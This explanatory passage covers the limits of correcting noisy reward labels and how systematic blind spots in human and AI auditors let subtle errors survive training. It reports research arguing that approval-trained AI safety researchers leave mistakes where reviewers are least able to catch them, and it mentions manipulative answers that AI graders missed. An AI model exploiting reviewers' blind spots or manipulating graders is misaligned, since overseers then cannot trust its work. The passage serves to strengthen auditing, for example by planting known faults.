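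The method can't repair a complete blind spot, because its guarantee requires a + m to be below one for every response, and m alone is one for wrong dates in the example. If the blind spot is nearly complete, the correction is very noisy. Suppose the teacher misses 90% of wrong dates and falsely flags 5% of good responses, so 1 − a − m is 0.05. The correction then turns a "bad" label into 19 and a "good" one into −1. Ten responses with wrong dates would on average have one "bad" label and nine "good" ones, which gives the correct mean of (19 − 9)/10 = 1. But the mean would be −1 if none happened to be labeled "bad", and 3 if two were. For faults like this, relabeling the affected responses is more reliable than correcting the loss.

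*CleanRM* also works only on labels for single responses, not on preference pairs.

### When the auditors have blind spots too

Human experts also make systematic mistakes, so repeated audits can leave behind the errors that experts are worst at finding. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. Developers train these systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

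The effect can arise without any intent to deceive. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 100 obvious faults, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 110 of the 200 faults, or 55%. If training then removes the same share of each kind, 10 obvious and 80 subtle faults remain. Reviewers with the same catch rates would now find 25 of the 90, or 28%. The number of faults found falls by 77%, while the true number falls by only 55%.

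Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be hard to spot for other reasons too. Some don't resemble human mistakes, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In their example, an AI agent tests another model for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, where that model might see it. AI systems also produce more work than people can review carefully. Different pieces of that work may share a hidden assumption, so ten results that agree can be weaker evidence than they seem.

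How much this matters depends on what the auditors have to judge. The argument concerns tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety. An expert can look up a date instead of relying on whether the answer sounds right. Auditors have much less protection when they judge whether an explanation is sound or advice is wise. Where possible, they should break such a judgment into claims they can check separately, although Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these smaller questions will still require judgment.

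People can also notice things that AI graders miss, as Liu and colleagues did when they read the manipulative answers in their experiments.

A developer can measure the auditors' miss rate by planting known faults among the outputs. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this for research, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them. If auditors catch 40 of 50 planted faults, they catch 80%, so finding 12 real faults suggests that there are about 15 in total. This estimate will be too low if the real faults are harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely once training has removed the obvious ones. The planted faults should therefore include subtle ones, such as a date that is wrong by one year in an otherwise accurate answer.
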